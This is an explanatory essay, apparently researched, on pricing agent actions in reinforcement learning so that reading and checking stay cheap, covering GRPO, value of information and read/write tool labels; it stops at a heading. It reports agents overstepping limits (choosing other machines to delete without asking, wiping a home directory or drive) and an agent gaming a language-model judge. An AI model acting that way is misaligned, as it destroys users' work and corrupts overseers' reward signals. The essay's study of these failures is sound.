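# Pricing agent actions so that information gathering and checking stay cheap

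## Why it matters what an agent is charged for looking and checking

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions in an environment and reading the results. The model only produces text. A program around it picks out the requests to act, carries them out and adds the results to what the model reads next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. Each request is called a tool call, such as a search, a file read, a test run or a payment. The agent repeats this loop until it submits an answer or something stops it. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the reasoning, tool calls, results and final answer.

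Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the old files in a folder of reports. The agent can first list the folder to see names, dates and sizes. This is a read action, which returns information and leaves the environment unchanged. It can also do a dry run, in which the delete command prints the names of the files it would remove without removing them. This is a test action, which tries something out where its effects are contained, as a unit test does for code. Deleting the files is a write action because it changes the environment, as do sending, buying and overwriting. In most such folders, every file with an old date can be deleted. Suppose, though, that one folder in twenty holds an old file that somebody still needs, perhaps a template that a monthly script opens, and that the agent can spot it from the listing.

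Requests like this are common and riskier than they look. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives "clean the folder" as an example of a simple instruction that can mask commands that destroy data.

### How a reward becomes behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the outcome. The agent's policy, its tendency to take one action or another in a given situation, is stored in the neural network's weights, which determine how probable each next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Training shifts the weights so that the tokens in well-rewarded attempts become more probable. When the reward comes only at the end, it doesn't show which actions earned it. This process can also teach an agent to check its work. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), the company used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to train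 GPT-5-Codex to run tests repeatedly until they passed, among other things.

Where a program can verify the outcome, developers often use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, the model might make four attempts at a folder that does contain a needed file, with a reward of 1 if only the right files are gone at the end and 0 otherwise. In three attempts, it lists the folder first and gets 1. In the fourth, it deletes everything with an old year in its name, including the template it needed to keep, and gets 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the first three attempts score +0.58 each and the fourth scores −1.73. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's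 score, including the tokens of the listing command, and training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. In the other nineteen folders, all four attempts get a reward of 1, so their scores are all zero and the model learns nothing from the group, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) points out.

### Why designers charge for actions at all

A price is the amount that each additional action subtracts from the reward used in training. Designers can charge it per step, per tool call or per token. A budget is a limit on the calls, tokens or money used for one task, whether the harness enforces it or the agent's instructions only state it. Charging for actions is an established practice. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists rewards that discourage tool calls among the recurring ideas in research on more efficient agents.

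Looking and checking can be expensive because a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness resends the whole context on every turn: instructions, earlier reasoning, and every past tool result. Providers charge only 5 to 10% of the price of new input for text they have recently processed. Even so, *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that re-reading old context made up as much as 73% of the total cost of agent runs. At similar context sizes, runs with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much as those with fewer.

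Park and colleagues paid $0.22 per million tokens of re-read context for the model Claude Opus 5.5. At that rate, listing a folder costs about 2.2 cents when the context has reached 100,000 tokens, and a tenth of that at 10,000 tokens, even though the command and output are the same. The cost of a short look therefore depends mostly on how late in the task it comes, so a fixed price per call is too high early in the task or too low late in it.

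Looking and checking also make the user wait. Each call to the model has a fixed delay before the model generates anything. *Agent Capsules* (2026) breaks this delay down into the network round trip, queueing on the server and processing of the prompt. Even if a file system lists a folder almost instantly, the user still waits for another full turn.

Some agents also fail to stop. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 faults, in 47 of the projects, that could keep an agent running without any effective limit. In one, the program keeps calling the model as long as the model's output includes another web search request, and adds each exchange to the history. The common frameworks offer a maximum number of turns, but developers leave it out or put it somewhere that doesn't cover the loop. A hard cap would fix code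 like this, but a price in training would not.

A price is more relevant to a model's own tendency to repeat itself. The open model in *RADAgent* (2026), a system that automates the processing of DNA sequencing data, tended to repeat a tool call instead of finishing. An automatic prompt to summarise stopped the loop in 12 of 14 cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists blunter guards, such as a cap of 50 steps or a detector that flags a loop when the same tool gets the same arguments twice within a set number of steps. That detector would wrongly flag an agent that lists a folder, deletes the old files and lists the folder again to confirm the result.

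### The folder with a flat price, and with none

If every call has a price of 0.1, an agent that deletes at once makes one call and gets nineteen folders in twenty right, for an average reward of 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. An agent that lists first makes two calls and gets every folder right, for a reward of 1 − 0.2 = 0.80. Listing raises the chance of success by 0.05 but takes 0.1 off the reward, so training moves the agent towards deleting without looking. The price on deletion has no such effect because the agent can't do the task without deleting, so a flat price on all calls in practice discourages only the optional ones, which here are the checks.

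Lowering the price looks like the remedy. At 0.01 per call, listing pays on average, 0.98 against 0.94. But GRPO works with relative scores, and these come out as follows for a group in which three attempts list and one does not:

| Attempt | Ordinary folder (19 in 20) | Folder with a needed file (1 in 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Lists, then deletes (three attempts) | reward 0.98, score −0.58 | reward 0.98, score +0.58 |
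| Deletes at once (one attempt) | reward 0.99, score +1.73 | reward −0.01, score −1.73 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes a difference of 0.01 in the ordinary folder as large as a difference of 0.99 in the dangerous one. Nineteen groups then push towards deleting immediately for every group that pushes the other way. A price of 0.001 would give the same scores, but with no price those nineteen groups would have no effect.

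The example is simpler than real training, where attempts differ in many other ways that dilute the effect of the price. The result also depends on the exact method. Dr. GRPO, one of the later variants that *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, drops the division, so listing would win here at any price below 0.05. Still, checking that the price is small isn't enough. The extreme outcome is call collapse, a training failure in which the agent learns to make almost no tool calls.

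Without a price on listing, an agent that lists the folder forty times before deleting earns exactly 1, the same as an agent that lists it once, so nothing in training discourages the other thirty-nine listings. Whoever pays for the run still pays for them. If the context starts at 10,000 tokens and each listing adds 500, the model reads 790,000 tokens of earlier context over the forty calls, against 10,000 for a single listing. Nearly half of that total comes from re-reading earlier copies of the same list. Each turn adds text that the model reads again on every later turn. OpenAI calls this growth "quadratic" in an account of its coding agent Codex reported by InfoQ (2026).

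Forty listings waste some money and some of the user's time, but too little looking can lose work for good, as has happened with deployed agents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes an internal case in which a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find those names where it looked, chose three other machines without asking, killed running processes and later acknowledged that unsaved work might be gone. Some users also lost files in July 2026. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), GPT-5.6 tried to redirect the variable that holds the home directory's path so it could use it for temporary files, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Printing the path first would have taken one read action and would probably have exposed the error. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App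 for Windows*, describes a case even closer to the folder example, in which an agent asked to delete unnecessary files in a project directory started wiping the whole drive, and the user lost about 700 gigabytes.

These cases give an idea of how much damage can follow when an agent fails to look once, but they aren't evidence that a price on tool calls caused it. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding work mainly to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively, and Sottiaux noted that the file deletions mostly happened with full access and no sandbox. The successor to GPT-5.6, the model in the virtual-machine and home-directory cases, also does better. In OpenAI's simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Rewards can be part of how developers reduce such misbehaviour. When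 training GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them alone.

### Useful caution and wasted effort

An action's real cost is the money, waiting and anything else it uses up. The price is a separate number that the designer picks. Judged by what the agent knew beforehand, a check is useful caution if its expected benefit exceeded its real cost, and any action is wasted effort if its expected benefit was below its real cost.

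If losing the template would mean an hour's work for somebody, say $50, then a one-in-twenty chance of preventing the loss makes the first listing worth $2.50, and the listing costs only a few cents. This expected gain from deciding after an observation instead of before it is called the value of information. The listing is useful caution in all twenty folders, including the nineteen where it turns up nothing, because the agent could not tell beforehand which folder it was dealing with. A second listing a moment later, with no reason to think anything has changed, is wasted effort, even if it happens to show a new file that a colleague saved in those few seconds.

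Judging checks by what they found would misjudge most good ones. It would be easier, though, because the trajectory records the result and does not directly record what the agent had reason to expect. Park and colleagues report that agents never used 36% of their tool outputs, but they counted a line of output as used only if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a file name or a number. An agent may never refer to any value in a listing that shows nothing wrong, even though that listing was the reason the deletion was safe. Some of the 36% must therefore be useful caution rather than waste, but the count alone doesn't show how much.

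Their tests on a large document collection also found that 42% of directory listings repeated one that an earlier or parallel session of the same model and harness had already made. This duplicated work, but the agents carried no memory between sessions, so each listing gave its agent new information and was quite possibly worth making. A price on listing would penalise the agent for something only the harness can fix, by keeping a map of the files between sessions.

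The first listing and the fortieth are the same command with the same output, so a charge on the command applies to both. If the command is exempt, the agent goes back to listing the folder forty times. A bonus for running it would encourage fake checks, in which the agent lists the folder and then deletes what it was already going to delete. Can a price remove the wasted effort and keep the useful caution, without rewarding fake checks?

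## Working out what a check is worth before setting its price

In the folder example, the first listing was worth the chance of a loss times the size of that loss, because the listing always shows the needed file and the agent would otherwise have deleted it. Most checks miss some errors and raise some false alarms, so valuing them takes a more general calculation. Statisticians worked it out long before language models, for people deciding whether to pay for a drug trial or the inspection of a batch of parts.

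### Perfect information and imperfect checks

In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) consider a person who must choose an act *a* without knowing the state of the world, *θ*. In the folder example, the act is deleting a file or leaving it, and the state is whether anybody still needs it. The utility u(a, θ) measures how well an act turns out in a given state. E[ ] averages over the states, weighting each by how probable the person thinks it is, and maxₐ means taking the act with the highest value.

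Somebody who has to act now can only average first and then choose, which gives maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]. Somebody who will learn the true state can choose afterwards, separately for each state, which gives E[maxₐ u(a, θ)] on average. The difference is the expected value of perfect information:

EVPI = E[ maxₐ u(a, θ) ] − maxₐ E[ u(a, θ) ]

A real check returns a result *z*, such as a listing or the output of a dry run, which makes some states more probable and others less. E[u(a, θ) | z] is the average utility of an act under these revised probabilities. Raiffa and Schlaifer call the worth of such a check the expected value of sample information:

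EVSI = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | z] ] − maxₐ E[ u(a, θ) ]

The outermost average is over the check's possible results. Subtracting the check's expected cost gives its expected net gain, and the check is worth making if that is positive. If no result would change the choice of action, the two terms are equal and the check is worth nothing, however much the person learns from it. No check can be worth more than the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), so the EVPI is also an upper limit on what to spend.

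The subtraction makes sense only if the losses from looking and the consequences of acting are measured on the same scale. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a clinic director who measures both in patients cured, comparing those the better drug will cure later with those whose treatment suffers during the trial. For a nuisance with no market price, they suggest asking how much the person would pay to avoid it. For an agent in training, the scale is reward, so the designer has to decide how many points to deduct for a lost file before deciding how many to deduct for a listing.

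### The deletion example

Suppose a right deletion earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 100 and leaving the file alone earns nothing. If 5% of deletions would be wrong, deleting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 points on average. Now suppose the agent can first run a check that catches 90% of errors and never raises a false alarm. If it leaves the file alone whenever the check finds a problem, it still earns an average of 9.5 points from right deletions, but it makes a wrong one in only 0.5% of cases, which loses 0.5 points. The total is 9.0, so the check is worth 4.5 points, compared with 5 for a perfect check.

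| Chance that deletion is wrong | Delete at once | Best choice without the check | Check, then choose | Worth of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.89 | delete, 9.89 | 9.98 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 4.5 | delete, 4.5 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 20% | −12 | leave, 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | −45 | leave, 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a price of 0.5, the agent checks folders where the chance of error is 5% and skips the check where it is 0.1%. Nobody has to label the two kinds of folder, as long as the agent can tell them apart and the reward includes the full loss from a wrong deletion.

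Whether the agent should skip the check at 0.1% depends on the check's real cost. If the 100 points represent the $50 template, a point is 50 cents and the check is worth 4.5 cents. A listing late in a task costs about 2.2 cents, so on money alone the check is still worth making, by a small margin. A price of 0.5 points equals 25 cents, more than eleven times the real cost.

The bottom rows of the table show that a check can become less useful as the agent becomes less sure. Once the chance of error passes one in eleven, deleting without a check does more harm than good on average, so the agent should leave the file alone by default. The check then helps by identifying deletions that would have been right. At a 50% chance of error, one in eleven files that pass the check would still be a mistake to delete. Deletion breaks even at that rate, so the check can't improve on leaving the file alone.

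False alarms lower these figures. If the check also flags 10% of correct deletions, its worth at a 5% chance of error falls from 4.5 to 3.55. At a 0.1% chance of error it falls to zero, because a sensible agent would delete flagged files anyway. Out of 10,000 files, the check would flag 9 that somebody needs and 999 that nobody needs. An agent that kept every flagged file would score about 0.91 points per file lower than one that never checked.

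### A grader that counts only successes

Many training tasks have a grader that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. Leaving the file alone then scores 0, the same as deleting it wrongly. A check that only makes the agent hold back adds nothing to the average score, because the agent succeeds 95% of the time with or without it. The check helps only if the agent also corrects the errors it catches, for instance by finding the file that the user did want to delete. The success rate then rises from 0.95 to 0.995, so the check is worth 0.045, and deducting 0.05 from the score for each check is enough to make the agent stop checking.

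That charge is proportionally the same as the earlier price of 0.5, since each is 5% of what a correct deletion earns. But the check is worth less under the grader, which has no penalty for errors. With the original stakes, correcting an error turns a loss of 100 into a gain of 10, so the check is worth 0.045 × 110 = 4.95 points, or 0.495 on the grader's scale. Without the penalty, it is worth one eleventh of that.

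Matching the price to the real cost doesn't solve the problem. If a correct deletion is worth $5 and scores 1, a listing that costs 2.2 cents should be priced at 0.0044. When the chance of error is 0.1%, that check adds only 0.0009 to the expected score, so an agent maximizing its score will skip it even at this accurate price. But the check is worth about 5 cents to the user, more than twice what it costs.

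The price of a read therefore has to be set together with the penalty for a wrong write. The designer can add a penalty of −10 for a wrong deletion to the reward, which raises the worth of the check at 0.1% to 0.0099, enough to justify checking at the accurate price. If the grader can't be changed, dividing the price of reads by eleven has the same effect on the choice between checking and not checking, but only for tasks where a wrong write does ten times as much harm as a right one does good. No single divisor is correct for a training set that mixes harmless edits with dangerous deletions. These figures are averages of the raw reward, and under GRPO a price that looks small enough on average can still discourage checking, as in the folder example.

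### From looking to thinking

An agent uses tokens for reasoning as well as for tool calls. Reasoning brings in no outside information, but it can change what the agent decides, so it has the same kind of value as a tool call that gathers information. In 1966, Ronald Howard used his information value theory to work out how much a company bidding for a contract should pay to learn the lowest rival bid. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) extends that theory from purchased information to information that comes from thinking. It builds on rational metareasoning, a theory of which computations are worth performing. Russell and Wefald used rational metareasoning in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* to choose which moves a game-playing program should examine next.

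De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give the value of a computation in this form:

VOC(c, b) = E[ maxₐ E[U(a) | b′] − maxₐ E[U(a) | b] ] − cost(c)

Here *b* is what the agent believes now, *c* is the computation, *b′* is what the agent believes afterwards and U(a) is the utility of an act. The outer average is over the beliefs the agent might hold afterwards. This formula is the same as the expected net gain of an imperfect check, with a computation in place of the observation. When no available computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

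In *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2026) proves that the value of a computation, before subtracting its cost, is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the result. The proof assumes that the agent weighs results correctly. The agent that obeyed every false alarm didn't, so it lost points even though the check was free. Tuisov also limits the theory to steps that matter only through the final decision and their own cost, which includes read and test actions but not write actions.

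De Sabbata and colleagues turned the value of computation into a training reward. For a question *x*, a chain of reasoning *z* and the correct answer *y*, the reward is

log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z)

where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the correct answer without the reasoning, π(y | z, x) is the probability with it, and γ is a price per token. The model wrote four chains for each question. The researchers kept those that scored above the question's average and trained the model on them, over five rounds. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, then averaged 146 tokens of reasoning, against 215 after a similar method that selected chains only for correct answers. Its accuracy was 63.5% against 61.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

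The trained models saved more on questions that they could already answer without reasoning, with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B writing up to half less, so the price did not simply shorten every answer. That is encouraging for anyone pricing checks, though the tests covered only science, common-sense, mathematics and logic questions, with no tools and no risk of damage. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) adds that the method tunes reasoning the model could already do and gives it no new way to monitor itself.

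Carrying the reward over to agents would also bring back the problem of the missing penalty. A log probability measures how much information the reasoning gives the model about the answer, but not how much harm a wrong answer would do. Tuisov shows that information gained and decision value coincide when the task is to state probabilities and the score is logarithmic. When the task is to choose an act, they can differ so much that picking the most informative computation captures an arbitrarily small share of the available value. For example, a designer who rewards reduced uncertainty would reward a long search to settle which of two equally useless files is older, even though the agent would delete both in any case.

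### Paying to look during a task

In the textbook version of reinforcement learning, the agent sees the state of its environment at every step for free. Active-measure models drop that assumption. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also whether to measure the state, and each measurement has a cost. The total to maximise is

Σ [ r(s, a) − k × m ]

where the sum runs over the steps, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, *k* is the cost of a measurement, and *m* is 1 if the agent measures and 0 if it doesn't. When it doesn't look, it has to act on what it believes the state to be, and that belief goes stale as the environment changes.

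Suppose the agent in the deletion example lists the folder and then works on something else. At each step there is a 0.1% chance that somebody starts to need a file the agent is about to delete, and listing the folder again would reveal this 90% of the time. A second listing is worth 0.09 points after one step, 0.45 after five, and 0.54 after six. If looking really costs 0.5 points, listing the folder again is wasteful up to the fifth step and worthwhile from the sixth, even though the command and perhaps its output are the same. An agent trained with this cost and the full penalty could learn when to look again by trial and error, without a designer writing a rule about repeated calls.

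Agents built on language models already work under a similar arrangement, since they learn about a file system only by making calls. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) treats document retrieval and unit tests as observations that carry a penalty. Thinking can be modelled the same way. In *Learning to select computations* (2017), the states are the agent's beliefs, the actions are computations, and one further action stops computing and makes the decision. Every computation has a negative reward, and any benefit arrives only with the final decision. This makes it hard for an agent to learn to look, because it receives the penalty for each look immediately and with certainty, while the loss that looking prevents appears at the end of only a few attempts, or of none if the error is rare enough.

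### Unknown probabilities

The deletion example took the 5% as given, but in practice somebody has to estimate it, and the answer can depend on that estimate. Raiffa and Schlaifer observe that starting assumptions often stop mattering once there is a good sample of data, but that the decision to sample at all can depend critically on them. This happens when there is only one chance to sample or when each round of sampling has a substantial fixed cost, as a tool call late in a long task does.

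They also show that even a large sample may not settle how likely an event is if the event never occurs in it. Suppose an agent has made 100 unchecked deletions without an error. A designer who began by treating every error rate as equally likely should now expect an error in about 1 deletion in 102, which makes the check worth 0.88 points. A designer who began almost certain that this kind of deletion goes wrong either practically never or practically always should now expect an error in about 1 in 10,000, which makes the check worth 0.009 points. At a price of 0.5 points, the check is worth making under the first designer's view but not under the second's.

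The agent's own confidence isn't a reliable estimate of the chance of error without further work, since Ding and colleagues found a model's stated confidence far from its actual accuracy until they corrected it. The size of the loss is uncertain too, but the designer needs only the difference in value between the wrong act and the right one, which Raiffa and Schlaifer call the opportunity loss. That difference is often easier to judge than the full value of either act. In the deletion example, perfect information is worth 5% of the 100 points lost by a wrong deletion, or 5 points. The 10 points for a right deletion don't affect this figure, as long as deleting is the better bet without a check.

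### Checks that pay off only together

Suppose that finding the needed template takes two steps: listing the old files and searching the scripts for the names of files they open. Neither step alone would change the agent's decision, but together they catch 90% of errors and are worth 4.5 points. If each step costs 0.5 points, doing both has a net gain of 3.5. But an agent that values each step separately would calculate a loss of 0.5 for either one, so it would skip both and delete the files immediately.

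This mistake comes from a shortcut that Russell and Wefald call the single-step assumption, which treats each computation as though it were the last before the decision. They show that the assumption does not hold in general. Even so, their Othello program, which used it, soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions. The shortcut does the most harm when information is useless until it is complete.

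*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case, in which a harness must decide how many tools from a ranked list to make available for a task. In the main set-up, a task has value 1 if the agent has every tool it needs and 0 otherwise, and each tool carries a penalty. The value of adding one more tool is then the probability that it completes the set. When two or more needed tools are missing, no single tool can complete the set, so a rule that looks only one tool ahead stops. The paper's method instead compares stopping now with the best longer list, using past tasks for which the needed tools are known. On a simulated retail customer-service benchmark, it cut the number of tools for reading information from 7 to 4.4 on average, with comparable task success.

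For an agent in training, the reward covers the whole attempt, so it can credit listing and searching as a pair, but only if some attempts include both. If a price has already made each action rare, attempts with both will be much rarer still, and the agent may never learn that doing both increases the reward.

Ranking checks by the ratio of value to cost can also mislead. Suppose one check is worth 4.5 points and costs 1, and another is worth 0.9 and costs 0.1. The second returns nine points for each point spent, twice the rate of the first, but an agent with time for only one should choose the first, because it gains 3.5 points after cost instead of 0.8. Tuisov therefore subtracts the cost from the value, and treats the ratio as a rule of thumb that needs further assumptions.

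### The cost of the calculation

A full calculation would compare stopping now with every check the agent could make next, then with every check it could make after each possible result, and so on to the end of the task. Tuisov notes that solving this exactly is generally as hard as the agent's original problem. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) prove hardness results for three versions of choosing among deliberation and information-gathering steps, and they expect most real systems to face these versions. Working out the exact value of every listing would take an agent far more computation than the listings themselves.

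Rough estimates do much better than this suggests. In *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, Tolpin and Shimony (2010) found that crude estimates of the value of information saved a good deal of computation when choosing measurements, with little loss in the quality of the final decisions. The deletion example shows why. A check before a deletion that the agent would otherwise make is worth at most the chance of error times the loss. At a 0.1% chance of error, that is 0.1 points, so a check that really costs 0.5 points isn't worth making even if it is perfect. At 5%, the maximum is 5 points, and a check with the same cost is worth making if it catches more than one error in ten. A designer can often be sure of that without knowing whether the check catches 60% or 90% of errors.

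## Sorting actions into reading, testing and writing

A training run can contain millions of calls, and nobody can estimate what each one is worth. A designer can instead roughly estimate the worth of each type of action and set one price per type. Reads and tests change little and can prevent large losses, so their prices should be close to zero, and most of the total price should fall on writes. This requires the type of every call to be available to the training program.

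### Where the labels come from

The most direct method is to have whoever writes a tool declare its type. *ARE* (Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2025) describes Agents Research Environments, Meta's platform for building simulated environments in which agents can train or take tests. Each tool is a Python function that its author marks as a read or a write. For example, searching emails is a read, and sending one is a write. The phone-like environment that comes with the platform has 101 tools, few enough to label by hand.

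*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent look before it writes. The system builds its list of writes automatically. For web services, it uses the HTTP method, the verb at the start of every web request. GET fetches something, while POST, PUT and DELETE usually create, replace or remove something, so the system lists every tool that uses one of those three. Where there is no such information, a language model reads each tool's description once and classifies the tool. Both approaches can misclassify tools. Some services accept long search queries through POST, which would put a harmless search on the list, and a description covers only what a tool is supposed to do, which may differ from what it does.

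The Model Context Protocol (2026) is an open standard through which programs called servers offer tools to AI applications. A server can attach four yes-or-no labels to each tool:

| Label | Meaning if yes | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't modify its environment | no |
| Destructive | It may delete or overwrite things, not just add them | yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | no |
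| Open-world | It may interact with outside parties, as a web search does | yes |

The Model Context Protocol's specification defines all of these labels as hints and tells applications never to base decisions about tool use on hints from a server they don't trust. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Many servers supply no labels, and their tools then count as destructive writes that can interact with outside systems.

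That default is cautious when an application is deciding whether to ask the user for permission, but it is the wrong default for pricing. Suppose a right result earns 1, a wrong deletion loses 10 and each write is charged 0.05. If a listing catches 90% of errors and the agent then corrects them, the listing is worth 9.9 times the chance of error. An unlabelled listing tool would be charged as a write, so the agent would gain from using it only when the chance of error is above about 1 in 200. At the listing's real cost of 0.0044, the agent would gain from checking down to about 1 in 2,250. Pricing a write as a read does less damage. A deletion tool labelled as a read avoids the 0.05 charge, but a wrong deletion still loses 10 as long as the grader detects the missing file. A designer who has to guess should therefore price an unlabelled tool as a read, while still treating it as a write when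 deciding whether to ask for permission.

None of these schemes has a label for test actions. A dry run of a deletion usually calls the same tool as the real deletion, with one extra argument, so the label has to go on the individual call rather than on the tool. The Model Context Protocol's interest group on tool labels has this on its agenda as "runtime annotations".

### Free reads in Gaia2

The clearest working example of an exemption for reads is the grader Meta built for Gaia2, a benchmark of 1,120 tasks in ARE's phone-like environment. The grader, called a verifier, checks only writes, so an agent can make any number of reads without penalty (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026, *Gaia2*). Many different searches can lead to the same correct result, so a grader that required specific reads would fail good attempts.

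For each task, human annotators recorded the smallest set of writes that solves it. The verifier first checks that the agent used each write tool exactly as many times as the annotated solution does, and fails the attempt if it didn't. It then pairs each annotated write with one of the agent's. It requires exact matches for details such as which email the agent answered, and uses a language model to judge details that can vary, such as the wording of a reply. It also checks that writes that depend on each other happened in the right order and, where the task sets a time, that they happened on time.

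To test the verifier, the researchers labelled 450 trajectories by hand as successes or failures. The verifier agreed with the human label on 98% of them. Of the trajectories it passed, 99% were real successes (a precision of 0.99), and it passed 95% of the real successes (a recall of 0.95). A language model that received the same criteria and all the agent's actions in one prompt agreed with the human label on only 72%, and nearly half of the trajectories it passed were failures. A grader can therefore ignore reads and still judge accurately. Neither paper compares training that penalizes reads with training that doesn't, so they don't show whether agents trained with the verifier check more.

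The exemption works because ARE treats writes so strictly. An agent that makes one unnecessary write loses the whole reward. Andrews and colleagues point out that this lets the verifier distinguish an agent that puts a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it from one that gets it right the first time. But an agent that sends itself a trial message to check the formatting also fails, because ARE has no category for tests.

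Questions to the user can be penalized in the same way. Sending the user a message counts as a write, ends the agent's turn and triggers the verifier. The annotated solution includes such a message in Gaia2's ambiguous tasks, but in other tasks an agent that stopped to ask whether anybody still needed a template would fail for asking. Asking is often the best check available before a deletion, so a designer who copies this scheme should treat questions separately from other messages.

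The scheme also needs tasks with only one correct set of writes. If the annotated solution sends a message through one chat app and the agent uses another, the attempt fails. For Gaia2, several annotators solved each task independently, and another confirmed that their solutions were consistent. Most programming tasks have many acceptable solutions, so nobody could annotate them with a single correct set of edits.

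Exempting reads didn't stop the agent from exploiting the verifier. In early reinforcement learning experiments that used the verifier as the reward, the agent learned to fill its final answers in search tasks with increasingly complicated code. The code contained no useful information but confused the language model judge into passing the answer. Andrews and colleagues call this "judge hacking", and they found that adding a check on the general style of messages was effective at preventing it. The final answer is the only write in a search task, and the weakness was in how the verifier judged it, so penalizing reads would not have helped.

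Across the 2025 models that Froger and colleagues tested, those that made more calls per task also tended to succeed more often. They take this as a sign of how important exploration is. But the models differ in many other ways, and a better model may make more calls because it keeps going for longer before it gets stuck. The relationship reverses within two model families, where the "thinking" versions of Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B took fewer steps than the ordinary versions and solved more tasks. An agent that makes more calls isn't necessarily checking better, so the correlation is no reason to reward agents for reading.

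### Free reads still take time

Even in Gaia2, an agent can't read forever, because a run ends after 200 steps, when the agent fills its context window or when time runs out. On some tasks the time limit matters much more than any price would. In one, the agent must message several colleagues about who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes. The verifier accepts an action that comes up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

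The simulated clock advances by the time the model takes to generate text. With this clock, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting solved 0.0% of the timed tasks, compared with 34.4% when every action counted as one second. The same change raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score from 8.1% to 26.7%. The models spent much of the lost time reasoning rather than reading, but each read adds another turn in which the model reasons before it acts. A limit of 30 minutes per task also lowered GPT-5's scores by about 10 points on tasks that mostly involve making changes and by about 20 on search tasks.

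A realistic clock in the training environment therefore limits reads even when the designer sets no penalty for them. The time an extra read takes doesn't matter when the user has all afternoon, but it can ruin the task when a cab has to arrive in three minutes. A fixed penalty per read would be the same in both cases.

### What agents fail to look up

Making reads free helps only if agents fail because they gather too little information. Jiang and colleagues examined 60 failed attempts by GPT-5-mini, 30 on AppWorld, where agents work across everyday apps such as email and shopping, and 30 on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. They asked whether the agent had the facts it needed when it took the write action that went wrong.

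| Main cause of failure | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never gathered the needed facts | 11 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| The agent had the facts but ignored them | 10 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Something else | 9 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

In one AppWorld failure, the user wanted a payment card deleted from every app. The agent deleted it from one app and assumed, without checking, that no other app stored it. Cheaper reads could plausibly help with failures like that, but they can't do much for an agent that acts against correct information already in its context.

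The samples are small, and the labels are rough. For AppWorld, a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, assigned the causes. For ALFWorld, a script labeled a failure "ignored" whenever the agent had seen the object it needed but didn't finish the task. That includes an agent that finds the right mug, heats it and fails to put it in the right place, even if it overlooked no fact, so the count of 20 of 30 is probably too high.

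ACCORD tries to prevent both problems while the agent is working. Whenever the agent proposes a write on AppWorld, the system holds it and calls a second agent, which searches the record so far for relevant facts and looks up missing ones with read-only calls. The second agent then approves or rejects the write. After a rejection, the first agent sees the conflicting evidence and tries again. With ACCORD, GPT-5-mini's success rate on the harder set of AppWorld tasks rose from 42.0% to 62.6%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, rose from 73.4% to 84.2%.

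Making writes wait accounts for only part of the gain, because ACCORD also tells the first agent, in its prompt, to explore and to inspect content instead of guessing. With those instructions alone, GPT-5-mini reached 60.4% on the harder tasks, so holding back writes added only 2.2 points there. On the easier set, holding back writes added 6.0 of the 14.3 points gained. When the agent instead reconsidered each write without looking anything up, success on the harder tasks fell slightly, to 40.1%. This fits with the main problem on these tasks being a lack of information rather than a lack of reflection.

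ACCORD is a scaffold around an existing model and changes no weights. Jiang and colleagues leave it to future work to train an agent to do these lookups by itself, but their figures give an idea of how a penalty on each call could affect that training. On the harder tasks, agents had made an average of 203 reads by their fifteenth write with ACCORD, against 123 without it. If success earned 1 and every call carried a penalty of 0.005, the penalty for the 80 extra reads would be 0.40, about twice what the 20.6-point gain in success would earn. This comparison is rough because attempts with fifteen writes may be longer than most. Still, training with that penalty would push an agent away from the behaviour that went with the improvement.

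### Calls that don't fit their label

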